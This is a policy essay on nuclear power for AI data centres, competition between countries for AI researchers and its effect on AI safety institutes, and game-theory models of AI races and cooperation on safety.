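Data centres need electricity day and night, which nuclear reactors can provide. A well-run reactor produces power for about 90% of the hours in a year, emits no carbon dioxide while operating, and can supply a gigawatt from a small site. Wind and solar power are often cheaper, but their output varies with the weather. Technology companies that need constant power and have climate targets therefore have good reason to be interested in nuclear energy.

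A single reactor cannot meet all of a data centre's needs. A typical reactor stops for several weeks every year or two to refuel, so a data centre with one reactor and no grid connection would need another full supply. According to the IEA, the power an AI data centre draws can also swing repeatedly by more than half its capacity within a second. A reactor cannot adjust that fast, so operators need batteries or the grid to absorb the changes. Most nuclear deals are therefore contracts for electricity delivered over the public grid.

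Data centres can get nuclear power in four ways, which differ greatly in cost and speed. In 2025, the owners or their customers gave the target dates below, but nuclear projects often miss such dates.

| Route | Project | Capacity | Cost | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy from a running plant | Clinton, Illinois, for Meta | 1,121 MW | Price undisclosed | June 2027 |
| Restart a closed plant | Crane, Pennsylvania, for Microsoft | 835 MW | $1.6 billion | 2027 |
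| Build large reactors | Sizewell C, England | 3,200 MW | £38 billion in 2024 prices | Mid-to-late 2030s |
| Build small reactors | Darlington, Ontario | 1,200 MW from four reactors | C$20.9 billion | First reactor in 2030 |

Buying electricity from a running plant is quickest because there is nothing to build. But if the plant would have stayed open anyway, the contract adds no electricity, and other customers must replace what the data centre takes. Meta can reasonably argue that its contract with the Clinton plant does add electricity, because state support for the plant ends in 2027 and its owner, Constellation, says the contract will keep it open and pay for a further 30 MW.

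The Crane plant is the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, where the other reactor partly melted down in 1979. Constellation closed it in 2019 because it was losing money, and is now restoring it under a twenty-year contract with Microsoft. The restoration costs about $1.9 million per megawatt, which is low for nuclear power, but few closed plants are in good enough condition to restart. The three American candidates, Crane, Palisades in Michigan and Duane Arnold in Iowa, would together supply a little over 2 GW, all of which Microsoft's planned site in Wisconsin could use.

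Large new reactors have a bad record in Western countries. The most recent American pair, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost about $35 billion for 2.2 GW and opened seven years late. Even so, the price might not deter a technology company. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs $44 billion per gigawatt, so a reactor as expensive as Vogtle would add only about a third to the bill, and it could run for sixty years. The long wait and the risk of paying for an unfinished plant are more serious obstacles.

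Small modular reactors, which produce up to about 300 MW each, are supposed to solve this through factory production. Darlington does not yet show savings, as its four reactors cost about C$17 million per megawatt, or roughly US$12 million to US$13 million. The first unit of a new design usually costs the most, so later ones may be cheaper. Technology companies are counting on that. Their conditional agreements to buy power from small reactors for data centres rose from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW, equivalent to 150 reactors of 300 MW each, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

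These agreements mostly resemble the investment pledges governments announce at summits. They depend on developers licensing and building reactors that do not yet exist, and a technology company may no longer want the power if its AI business shrinks. One of the firmer plans is Google's arrangement with the reactor company Kairos and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility, for a 50 MW reactor in 2030. It would supply about half the power for the 100 MW data centre in the Carnegie model.

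### A data centre in two years, a reactor in eight

Suppose a company gets approval for a one-gigawatt data centre at the start of 2027 and signs a contract for a new reactor the same day. The data centre is ready at the start of 2029. If the reactor takes eight years, it opens at the start of 2035, and the data centre needs another source of electricity for the six years in between. If the reactor takes twelve years, as large Western projects easily can, the gap is ten years.

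At full load, the data centre would use about 53 TWh in those six years. If its operator followed the four-year cycle in the Carnegie model, it would replace the first set of chips in 2033, before they could run on the new reactor's power. The reactor might still be a good investment, but it would supply the computers of the late 2030s.

In the meantime, the company has to use the grid or its own power station. In the United States, on-site power usually means gas. xAI's Colossus site in Tennessee uses turbines with roughly 460 MW of capacity, and Meta plans 400 MW of on-site power in Ohio. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American company can usually obtain its own power in one to two years.

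Gas is harder to use at gigawatt scale. The IEA calculates that reliable on-site supply requires 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre needs, so this company would have to install between 1.3 and 1.7 GW. Buyers of large turbines wait two to three years or more, according to the Carnegie study. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the agency's April 2026 report, puts the wait at five years. GE Vernova, one of the main manufacturers, has sold its output through 2028. A company that had not already ordered turbines would probably have to combine many smaller engines or open its data centre late.

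The IEA therefore doubts that on-site gas is always the faster choice. Kauf counts 47 GW of such projects planned for American data centres, but satellite images showed land clearing or construction at only about a fifth of them. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to be running by 2030, mostly in the United States. Most operators see gas as a temporary supply until they can connect to the grid. If the data centre in this example ran on gas for six years, even efficient plants would emit about 20 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a later nuclear contract would not remove those emissions.

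A reactor approved in 2026 is therefore very unlikely to affect which country trains the best AI models this decade. Countries that already have spare nuclear output, quick access to gas or spare grid capacity have the advantage now. Governments may still have good reasons to build reactors, including climate targets and energy security, but the race to build frontier AI is a weak reason to rush a safety review.

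### What governments are offering

The United States has set the most ambitious targets. On 23 May 2025, Donald Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power:

- One told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the independent agency that licenses civilian reactors, to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to rewrite its rules. It set a goal of raising capacity from about 100 GW to 400 GW by 2050.
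- Another called for ten large reactors to be under construction by 2030, and for 5 GW of extra output from existing plants.
- A third created a way to build test reactors under the Department of Energy without an NRC licence. It aimed to have three running by 4 July 2026.
- The fourth concerned national security. It told the department to treat AI data centres at its sites as critical defence facilities, and to get an advanced reactor running at one of its sites within 30 months.

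The Department of Energy chose eleven test projects that August. In October 2025 the government announced a partnership with the reactor maker Westinghouse and its owners to build at least $80 billion worth of large reactors. At Vogtle's cost per gigawatt, $80 billion would pay for about 5 GW, so the plan depends on building much more cheaply. To reach 400 GW by 2050, the country would have to add an average of 12 GW a year from 2026, about as much as the world started in 2025.

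The United States and Britain also agreed to cooperate on nuclear power when they signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* in September 2025. The memorandum aims to complete reactor design reviews within two years and site licensing within one, and to end both countries' dependence on Russian nuclear fuel by the end of 2028. It is not legally binding and commits no money, and Washington suspended the wider deal that December.

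France can offer nuclear power much sooner, because it already has 57 reactors and exported a net 89 TWh of electricity in 2024, equivalent to about 10 GW of constant supply. Data centres can sign long contracts with EDF, the state-owned operator, for a share of its nuclear output. The customer pays part of the cost in advance and accepts some of the risk that reactors produce less than expected. These contracts let France attract data centres without building new reactors, but each one leaves less power for export or for replacing oil and gas at home. EDF does not expect the first of its six planned new reactors until 2038.

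In December 2025, India's parliament passed the SHANTI Act, which ended decades of state monopoly by letting private companies own and operate nuclear plants. The act also removed a rule that had exposed equipment suppliers to large claims after an accident, which foreign manufacturers had long cited as a reason for staying out of India. India aims to increase its nuclear capacity from about 9 GW to 100 GW by 2047, but the act will do little for a data centre that opens in 2028.

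China builds reactors faster and more cheaply than any other country. In April 2025 its government approved ten reactors costing about 200 billion yuan in total, or $2.7 billion each, compared with more than $17 billion for each reactor at Vogtle. Chinese builders often finish a reactor in five to six years. Most of this programme would make sense without AI, because it replaces coal and supplies a growing economy.

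A shortage of chips limits China's AI companies more than electricity does. China generates almost two and a half times as much electricity as the United States, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues judge that it has more than enough for every chip it can plausibly make. By their measure, it probably made only 1% to 4% as many AI chips as the United States in 2025. More American reactors would not change China's chip supply, but they could help American companies use the chips they already have access to.

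The United Arab Emirates has four South Korean reactors at Barakah, with 5.6 GW of capacity, which supply about a quarter of its electricity. Each took about eight years to build, a good result for a country with no previous nuclear plants. The UAE can connect data centres quickly mainly because the state controls its utilities, but Barakah gives it more low-carbon power to offer. Saudi Arabia also wants reactors, and in November 2025 it and the United States declared that they had finished negotiating terms for nuclear cooperation. The talks had been difficult partly because the Saudi government wanted the option of enriching uranium, which can also provide material for weapons.

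### Does faster licensing weaken safety?

Supporters of faster licensing argue that much of the delay adds nothing to safety. If British and American engineers assess the same reactor design, each team can use the other's calculations and spend its time on what differs, such as flood risk at a particular site. American and Canadian regulators worked this way on the design for Darlington under a 2019 agreement, and Britain joined them in a wider arrangement in March 2024. This cooperation began before the rush to power data centres and has continued during it.

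A quick review can also be careful. The NRC approved a revised reactor design from NuScale in May 2025 after about 22 months. Its staff did almost all of that work before Trump's orders, under the existing rules. They had already reviewed an earlier version of the design, and building on previous work in this way can save regulators a lot of time.

Critics worry that deadlines will arrive while serious questions are still open. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, warned that the orders would weaken independent oversight. The orders also directed the NRC to reconsider the principles that any dose of radiation adds some risk of cancer and that operators should keep doses as low as they reasonably can. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of the NRC's commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a specific reason. Commissioners may find it harder to refuse a licence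 if they can be dismissed over an unwelcome decision.

Shorter licence reviews may also save less time than supporters hope. Vogtle's operator applied for its licence in 2008 and received it in 2012, then needed about eleven more years to finish the first reactor. Halving the review would have saved two years out of fifteen. Unfinished designs, faulty components and inexperienced builders caused much of the delay, and a shortage of trained workers could also delay the next projects.

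The critics' case is stronger against the American orders than against the British-American plan, because the orders put political pressure on the regulator while loosening its standards. The plan keeps two regulators, and the second may notice what the first missed, provided that each can still reject the other's conclusions. If one simply accepts the other's approval to meet the two-year target, a mistake by the American regulator, for example, could be repeated in Britain.

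Under the same memorandum, the two countries' AI institutes are to work towards best practices for measuring AI models and to exchange staff. It gives the institutes no power to stop a company from releasing a model, whereas nuclear regulators that share their work can still refuse to license a reactor.

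## How countries compete for AI skills, and what this does to safety institutes

The British and American institutes plan to exchange specialists, but few people have the necessary skills. Someone who can test a frontier model can usually help to build one too, so the institutes compete for staff with AI companies and with governments trying to create a national AI industry. If institutes lose staff faster than they can replace them, joint safety work will suffer even if ministers promise at summits to cooperate.

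### Researchers, electricians and everyone else

Governments use the word "skills" for three different groups of people. The smallest is the researchers and engineers who can build or test frontier models, probably a few thousand people worldwide. Universities can teach mathematics and programming, but researchers learn how the largest models behave mostly by working on them, and only a few companies have enough chips to train one. To get such people soon, a country has to attract them from abroad.

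Data centres and power stations need electricians, engineers and nuclear workers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 81,000 openings for electricians a year in the decade to 2034, many of them to replace people who retire or change jobs. An apprenticeship takes four or five years, while a data centre takes one or two to build, so a country with too few electricians when a project starts cannot train more in time. Companies often bring in specialists from abroad instead, but immigration enforcement can disrupt this. In September 2025, American immigration officers detained more than 300 South Koreans at the site of a battery factory in Georgia. A shortage of electricians can delay data centres, but it does not draw staff away from safety institutes.

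Most training programmes are for the general workforce. In January 2026 the British government set a target of giving 10 million workers basic AI skills by 2030. Countries don't need to take these workers from one another, because teaching a nurse in Britain to use a chatbot doesn't reduce the number of nurses in Canada.

Mass training can still compete with safety for ministers' attention. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions before the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. But the two overlap, because capacity-building includes public institutions as well as training, and a country without specialists can't contribute much to testing models.

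### The American visa charge

Many foreign technology workers in the United States hold an H-1B visa, which an employer sponsors for someone with a degree and specialised knowledge. It lasts three years and can be extended for three more. The annual limit is 65,000 visas, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026).

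On 19 September 2025 Donald Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 with each new H-1B visa application. The White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025) imposed the charge for twelve months and allowed exemptions for individuals or whole companies. A month later, the immigration service said the charge applied only to people outside the country. This greatly reduced its effect on AI research, because many foreign researchers come to America as students and change their visa when they find a job.

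The charge then had a confusing year in court:

- In December 2025 a judge in Washington upheld it under the president's power to restrict the entry of foreigners.
- In June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin ruled against it in a case brought by 20 states, as CBS News reported in *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026). The court found that it was an unlawful tax.
- In July an appeals court refused to revive it. The three judges thought the government was unlikely to win, according to JURIST's *US appeals court continues ban on $100K fee for H-1B visas* (2026).
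- In September Trump extended the charge for another year, but a judge in a separate case blocked it on procedural grounds.

The Department of Homeland Security has suspended the charge while the cases continue, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP) in *Visa and immigration policy* (2026). But in August the department proposed a new fee of $103,265 on every H-1B application that counts towards the annual limit. Universities and non-profit research organisations would not pay it, because they are exempt from the limit. Companies, including AI companies, would have to pay it even for foreign students already in the country, whom the original charge spared. AIP expects legal challenges, because the law ties such fees to the cost of processing applications.

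The richest AI companies could afford either charge. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee, so $100,000 would be about 7% of one year's award. A start-up would find it much harder to pay. The most accomplished researchers can also apply for an O-1 visa, which is for people of extraordinary ability and is exempt from the charge. The charge has probably kept few frontier researchers out directly. Uncertainty may deter more of them, since someone choosing between Toronto and San Francisco can't tell what the US visa rules will be next year.

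### What other countries offer

Other governments have tried to attract people the United States might lose. The figures below come from those governments' announcements of their schemes.

| Place | Scheme | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| China | K visa, from October 2025 | Entry for young science and technology graduates without an employer's invitation |
| Britain | Global Talent Fund, June 2025 | £54 million over five years for 60 to 80 researchers and team members |
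| European Union | Choose Europe for Science, May 2025 | €500 million for 2025 to 2027 |
| Canada | Research talent programme, late 2025 | Up to C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers |

The Chinese government approved its visa in August, before Trump imposed the American charge. The visa took effect ten days after the charge, and many commentators mistook it for a reply. It was unpopular with many young Chinese, as almost 19% of young people looking for work in the cities in August could not find any. The rules also left it unclear at first whether holders could take ordinary jobs.

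The British scheme works out at £675,000 to £900,000 per person over five years, including research costs. Canada plans to spend up to C$1.7 million on each researcher. These are generous sums for a university, but an average OpenAI employee may receive more than the British amount in stock in a single year. The schemes also cover every science from oncology to physics, so only a fraction of the money will go to AI and very little to AI safety.

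The clearest evidence that such offers can attract interest comes from Canada. In July 2023 it offered work permits to up to 10,000 people who held H-1B visas in the United States, and applications reached the limit within two days. Some applicants may only have wanted a fallback in case they lost their American visa, so fewer than 10,000 probably moved.

### Where AI researchers train and work

The best-known data on AI researchers' movements come from the *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024) by MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy. The tracker covers researchers who had papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019 or 2022, and treats them as roughly the top fifth of the field. It uses the country of a researcher's first degree as their country of origin.

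| Share of these researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| Took their first degree in the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Worked in China | 11% | 28% |
| Worked in the United States | 59% | 42% |

The conference grew from about 1,400 accepted papers to about 2,700 in those three years. If the number of authors grew at the same rate, the number working in the United States rose by more than a third even as their share fell, so the smaller share does not necessarily mean that researchers left America in large numbers. China's gain came largely from training many more researchers and employing them at home.

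The data also stop in 2022, before ChatGPT changed the industry and before any of the visa schemes above. They leave out researchers whose employers keep their work secret, as leading companies now do more often. Conference papers are also a rough measure of who can train or test a frontier model.

The Carnegie Endowment followed up 100 Chinese researchers from the 2019 data who had been working at American institutions, and found that 87 were still doing research at one in 2025. This is good evidence that established researchers tend to stay, though it offers little evidence about younger people who are still deciding where to study. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution studied about 200 researchers who had written papers for DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, and found that more than half had never left China to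 study or work.

American visa policy has little effect on researchers who never apply for a visa. Their growing number could make safety cooperation harder in another way, because fewer researchers will have worked in both countries and have former colleagues in the other country. These informal contacts matter most when governments distrust each other.

### What the British institute can pay

A safety institute has to recruit from the same small group of researchers as AI companies, and it usually pays much less. In autumn 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute offered most recruits to its Misuse Red Team between £65,000 and £145,000. The team attacks the safeguards that stop people using AI models to do harm, to find their weaknesses. In its job advert, *Misuse Red Team*, the institute asks for experience of training, fine-tuning or evaluating large language models, which AI companies also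 look for.

The institute pays more than normal civil service rates by adding a "technical allowance" to a base salary. At the top level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The employer also pays 28.97% of the base into a pension, or about £21,600, which brings the package to nearly £167,000. OpenAI's average stock award is worth roughly seven times the institute's top salary, and employees receive it on top of their pay. This comparison is rough because shares can lose value and a company's London staff may earn less than its staff in California.

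Some senior people accept the lower pay. Geoffrey Irving had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he became a research director at the British institute in 2024 and later its chief scientist. In *Why I joined AISI*, he argued that coordination on AI was important and under-resourced. The institute also offers things that are hard to get elsewhere, including access to several companies' models before release and direct contact with ministers.

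One specialist can contribute a lot to international work. In Irving's first days in the job, colleagues asked him to check the technical wording of the safety commitments that companies were about to make at the Seoul summit, as he recalls in *Reflections on AISI*. A government without anyone at his level would have had to rely more on the companies' own experts.

Britain's AI Security Institute hires people of nearly all nationalities for technical jobs and sponsors their visas, according to its *Careers* page. But some posts need security clearance, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, or ten for the highest level. If more of the work becomes secret, fewer of the foreign researchers Britain is trying to attract will be able to do it.

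Early on, the AI Security Institute reported having more than 30 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and DeepMind. It has almost certainly grown since, because its team on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) has split into several teams. It now calls itself the largest team in the world devoted to understanding the risks of advanced AI. An institute this large can still have high turnover, so its departures also need to be examined.

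### Who left, and why

By November 2026, Britain's institute had lost its chief scientist, its full-time chief technology officer and a research director, the Oxford professor Yarin Gal. These are serious losses for a young organisation, but the two most senior departures had little to do with competition. Irving, the chief scientist, left to return to California for family reasons. He is starting a non-profit for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, and will continue to advise the institute. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, stepped back at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

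Neither Irving nor Leung left for a company or a national AI project, though people don't always give all their reasons for leaving a job. Junior researchers may also leave for better pay without any announcement.

Matt Clifford's career fits the theory better. He helped to organise the Bletchley summit and later wrote the British government's plan for AI growth. In September 2026 he resigned as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, after taking a job at Anthropic. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reports that members of Parliament wanted to know how the government had cleared the conflict of interest. ARIA funds some safety research but is not a safety institute, so his departure is at most indirect evidence about the institutes.

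The American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has had more trouble keeping leaders. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after the change of government, and then joined Anthropic. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had done research at Anthropic and OpenAI, as CAISI's new director. It dropped him while he was completing the formalities and appointed Chris Fall instead (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). Fall resigned after three months (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The head of NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, was to take over as acting director (MeriTalk, *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*).

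Burns, a researcher from two leading companies, was willing to run the institute, but the government turned him away. His case suggests that private-sector pay is not the only reason safety institutes struggle to recruit.

NIST and the institute had also lost staff in 2025. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, linked this to government cuts and to the institute's association with the Biden administration's focus on risk. That supports the view that a change of government caused much of the damage. Its effect is hard to separate completely from that of national competition, because Trump's desire to win the AI race was one reason his priorities differed from Biden's. CAISI has since tried to rebuild. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited experts to apply for federal jobs or come as guest researchers, who can help without giving up their careers elsewhere.

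Anthropic and OpenAI would want good researchers even if no government cared where they lived, so the salaries they offer don't only reflect competition between countries. Governments add to the demand when they subsidise AI companies or recruit specialists for their own projects, but nobody has measured how much of the pay gap they cause. A resignation for a higher salary is therefore weak evidence that national competition has crowded out safety work.

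### Competition inside government

Other parts of government may threaten the institutes more directly. In June 2026, Trump signed a memorandum that proposed a national security reserve of AI specialists from the private sector. Tanner and colleagues explain that an executive order that month put the Treasury and two security agencies in the lead on access to new frontier models and gave NIST only a consultative role. An expert who wants to influence American policy on frontier models now has good reason to work for one of those agencies instead of CAISI.

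The HM Treasury announcement *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) included a £100 million laboratory for AI and biosecurity and a £70 million centre to find weaknesses in computer systems. Both will need people with skills that the AI Security Institute also uses, though the same package gave the institute more money. Staff who move to the new laboratory would still be working on AI's dangers, but they might work less with other countries, because a national laboratory's first job is domestic.

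Ministers have also pushed existing research bodies towards defence. In 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, to concentrate on defence and security, and said its long-term funding could be reviewed. The Independent reported that staff feared losing £100 million and warned regulators that the institute might collapse, and that its chief executive later stepped down. This is the clearest example of the British government using money to redirect AI researchers, although the institute worked mostly on subjects other than frontier safety.

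The AI Security Institute's staff may spend more time on defence without changing employer. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* criticised the AI Security Institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. AI Now, a research group often critical of the industry, saw this as a turn towards military and intelligence use of frontier AI. Some of the work could still improve safety, since a test for dangerous cyber capabilities is useful to civilians too, but governments share secret results with fewer partners.

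Growth policy can take up senior people's time in the same way. Leung was both the prime minister's AI adviser and the institute's technology chief, and the AI minister credited her with establishing the AI Growth Zones. The days she spent on planning rules and grid connections left her less time for the institute. But her double role also put someone who understood the dangers of AI close to decisions about growth, which a government trying to separate the two subjects would not have done.

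### A larger pool

A country that attracts more AI researchers also has more people who might work on safety. If a scheme brought in 500 researchers and 3% chose safety, it would add 15 specialists, half as many as the British institute's early technical staff. The other 485 might make models more capable, which would create more safety work for the 15. The availability of safety jobs and research grants matters more to whether this trade-off is worthwhile than the total number of researchers who come.

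Britain provides some of both. The AI Security Institute has put more than £15 million into research grants, which let people work on its problems from a university or a non-profit. Irving thinks this outside work matters more than he once did. When he left DeepMind, he believed most of the technical safety work he cared about belonged inside AI companies, because they had the best access to models. He now calls that "a bad take" and argues that company researchers tend to settle on a narrow set of approaches.

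Irving's move to California is a loss for the British institute, but his new organisation may train researchers whom the institute later hires. Smaller countries are less likely to benefit in this way. An institute with only a few specialists can lose its best one to London as easily as to San Francisco. If that person joins the British institute, the network of institutes has the same number of experts but fewer governments able to check a test result for themselves.

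## Why competition might weaken cooperation, and why it might not

A government that competes for data centres, electricity and skilled people may harm joint safety work without meaning to, because its money and staff are limited and other governments react to what it does. Simple models of rivalry can show when competition would be damaging, and therefore what evidence to look for, but they can't show what has happened since 2024.

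### Two states with ten units each

Suppose two states each have 10 units to divide between AI infrastructure and safety work that both can use, such as tests for dangerous capabilities. Each unit of infrastructure returns 1.0 to the state that funds it and reduces the other state's return by 0.4, perhaps because a company that builds in one country no longer builds in the other. Each unit of safety work returns 0.7 to each state.

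| | B builds infrastructure | B funds safety |
|---|---|---|
| A builds infrastructure | 6 each | A gets 17, B gets 3 |
| A funds safety | A gets 3, B gets 17 | 14 each |

Each state gains more from infrastructure than from safety, whatever the other does, because infrastructure returns 1.0 and safety returns 0.7. Both therefore build infrastructure, and each ends with 6 after subtracting 4 from its return of 10 for the damage from its rival's investment. Each would have had 14 if both had funded safety, which makes this what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

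Now suppose that the first half unit each state spends on safety returns 1.5 to each of them. That half unit might pay for a small team that checks whether a model helps people make biological weapons. It would return only 0.5 as infrastructure, so both states fund the team even if they don't trust each other. They still put their other 9.5 units into infrastructure, and each ends with 8.7. States can therefore keep funding cheap safety work during a race, although both would do much better if they spent more on it.

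The 0.4 does not affect these choices, because the damage falls on the other state. A more damaging contest makes both states poorer but gives neither a new reason to cut safety. If a state wants its rival to do badly, however, shared safety work becomes less attractive because it also helps the rival. A state that counts each unit its rival gains as a loss to itself of more than about 0.59 stops funding even the cheap half unit. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses a similar formula, in which each country subtracts part of its rival's capability from its own, and concludes that both will cut safety to the minimum. In these models, hostility threatens cheap safety work more than investment does.

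Governments also deal with each other year after year. Suppose that in the first version of the example, each state would abandon joint safety work for good if the other cheated. Cheating would bring 17 instead of 14 for one year, then 6 instead of 14 in every later year. A state would keep its promise if it valued next year's returns at more than 27% of this year's. If it could hide the cheating for two years, that threshold would rise to 52%. Agreements are therefore easier to sustain when each side can see what the other is doing.

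### A race to build the first AI

The best-known model of an AI race is in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between zero and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

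A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus e, where e is the enmity between the teams. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. A team that cuts its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ, and beating a rival is worth s times e. But if there are n teams, it would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases the cut only makes a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when

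s = µ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose full safety. With two teams and µ and e both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | µ | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
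|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The danger falls when enmity is lower or when µ is higher, which means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Extra teams usually increase the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. In that case, having more teams makes the winner less likely to be a weak one that took risks to catch up.

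Information raises the danger because teams can use it to see when cutting safety would help them. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader has a 30% chance of avoiding disaster. Knowing nothing about capabilities is at least as safe for the teams as knowing something. But once each team knows its own capability, sharing that information can reduce the danger if enmity is low, as the second row shows.

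### Rivals that can watch and respond

The teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety level once and can't react to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and the danger begins when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it. A disaster would end both firms' profits. Both firms race if the risk is low, while the leader slows down out of self-interest if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

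Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. A firm that can hide new capabilities can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it has more to gain from breaking an understanding. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when the risk is high, firms want to stop only if their rivals stop too. If they can't monitor each other well, each keeps going in the hope that the other will stop first.

Armstrong and colleagues considered a different situation, which explains the apparent contradiction with these results. Information can make a race worse when rivals have no way to restrain each other, but it can help them keep an agreement when they do. Joint testing by safety institutes is therefore more useful if governments also have some agreement about what to do with the results. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about firms, but think their conclusions may also apply to the United States and China.

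Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states directly. Each can pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost all economically important work. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. They find four possible situations:

- Harmony. Both states pause because a catastrophe would cost more than winning could bring.
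- Preemption. Both race because they fear losing more than they fear catastrophe. This is most likely when they are almost level.
- Trust. Each would pause if it could be confident that the other would too.
- Subversion. The leader pauses, and the state behind it races to overtake.

Diplomacy can help most in the third situation, where both states want the same thing and only doubt stops them from cooperating. Roussel and colleagues argue that such restraint is becoming more realistic because fear of losing control of AI is growing. Their evidence is partly open letters and opinion polls, which may have little influence on a defence ministry. Two of the group also work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

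### How a contest for data centres differs

Armstrong's teams compete for one prize, and skimping on safety helps them win it. Neither is true of most countries that want data centres. If Finland wins a site, Canada can still win the next one. A month of extra safety tests on a model doesn't delay construction in either country, and most host governments don't develop frontier models themselves.

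Tax competition is a closer comparison for these countries. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a tax on data centres in one place could push computing to places with lower taxes, and that governments could limit this by coordinating. Safety rules could also push computing elsewhere if they applied only to models trained in a particular country. A rule that covers every model sold there is harder to escape by moving a data centre. According to Harvard Law School's (2026) announcement of a talk on the AI race, American states once offered technology companies deregulation as well as the tax breaks they still use to attract companies.

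The United States and China are closer to Armstrong's teams, because their companies train frontier models and more chips let them do it sooner. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, describe how the contest between the two countries could reinforce itself. A shortage of chips, electricity, water or skilled workers leads a country to invest, and the new capacity creates demand that causes the next shortage. If each country also watches its adversary's AI power, growth in one country's power prompts the other to invest more, and each may try to damage the other's supplies. Clancy and Naugle map these causes but don't measure them, so we can't judge from their model how strong the cycle is.

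*The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) also argues that AI is a real race, in which coming first is decisive, only for the United States and China. Other countries, on this view, can get AI that is good enough for their purposes without training frontier models, because open-weight models have kept catching up with the frontier within months. If Späth is right, many governments are spending as though they had to win a race when they don't, and they could cooperate on safety while giving up little.

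### Rivalry and mistrust

The policy debate has four competing positions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes a strong case that rivalry undermines caution. The paper warns of a security dilemma, in which the steps one country takes to protect itself make another feel less safe. AI could make this worse than earlier arms races did, because a government can count its rival's missiles but can't reliably measure its rival's AI. It may therefore prepare for the worst, which gives it reasons to shorten safety tests, keep results secret and suspect that a proposal for joint limits is a trick.

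American rhetoric may already be adding to the suspicion. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match the most capable humans at most mental tasks. Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race has led American politicians to sacrifice regulation at home.

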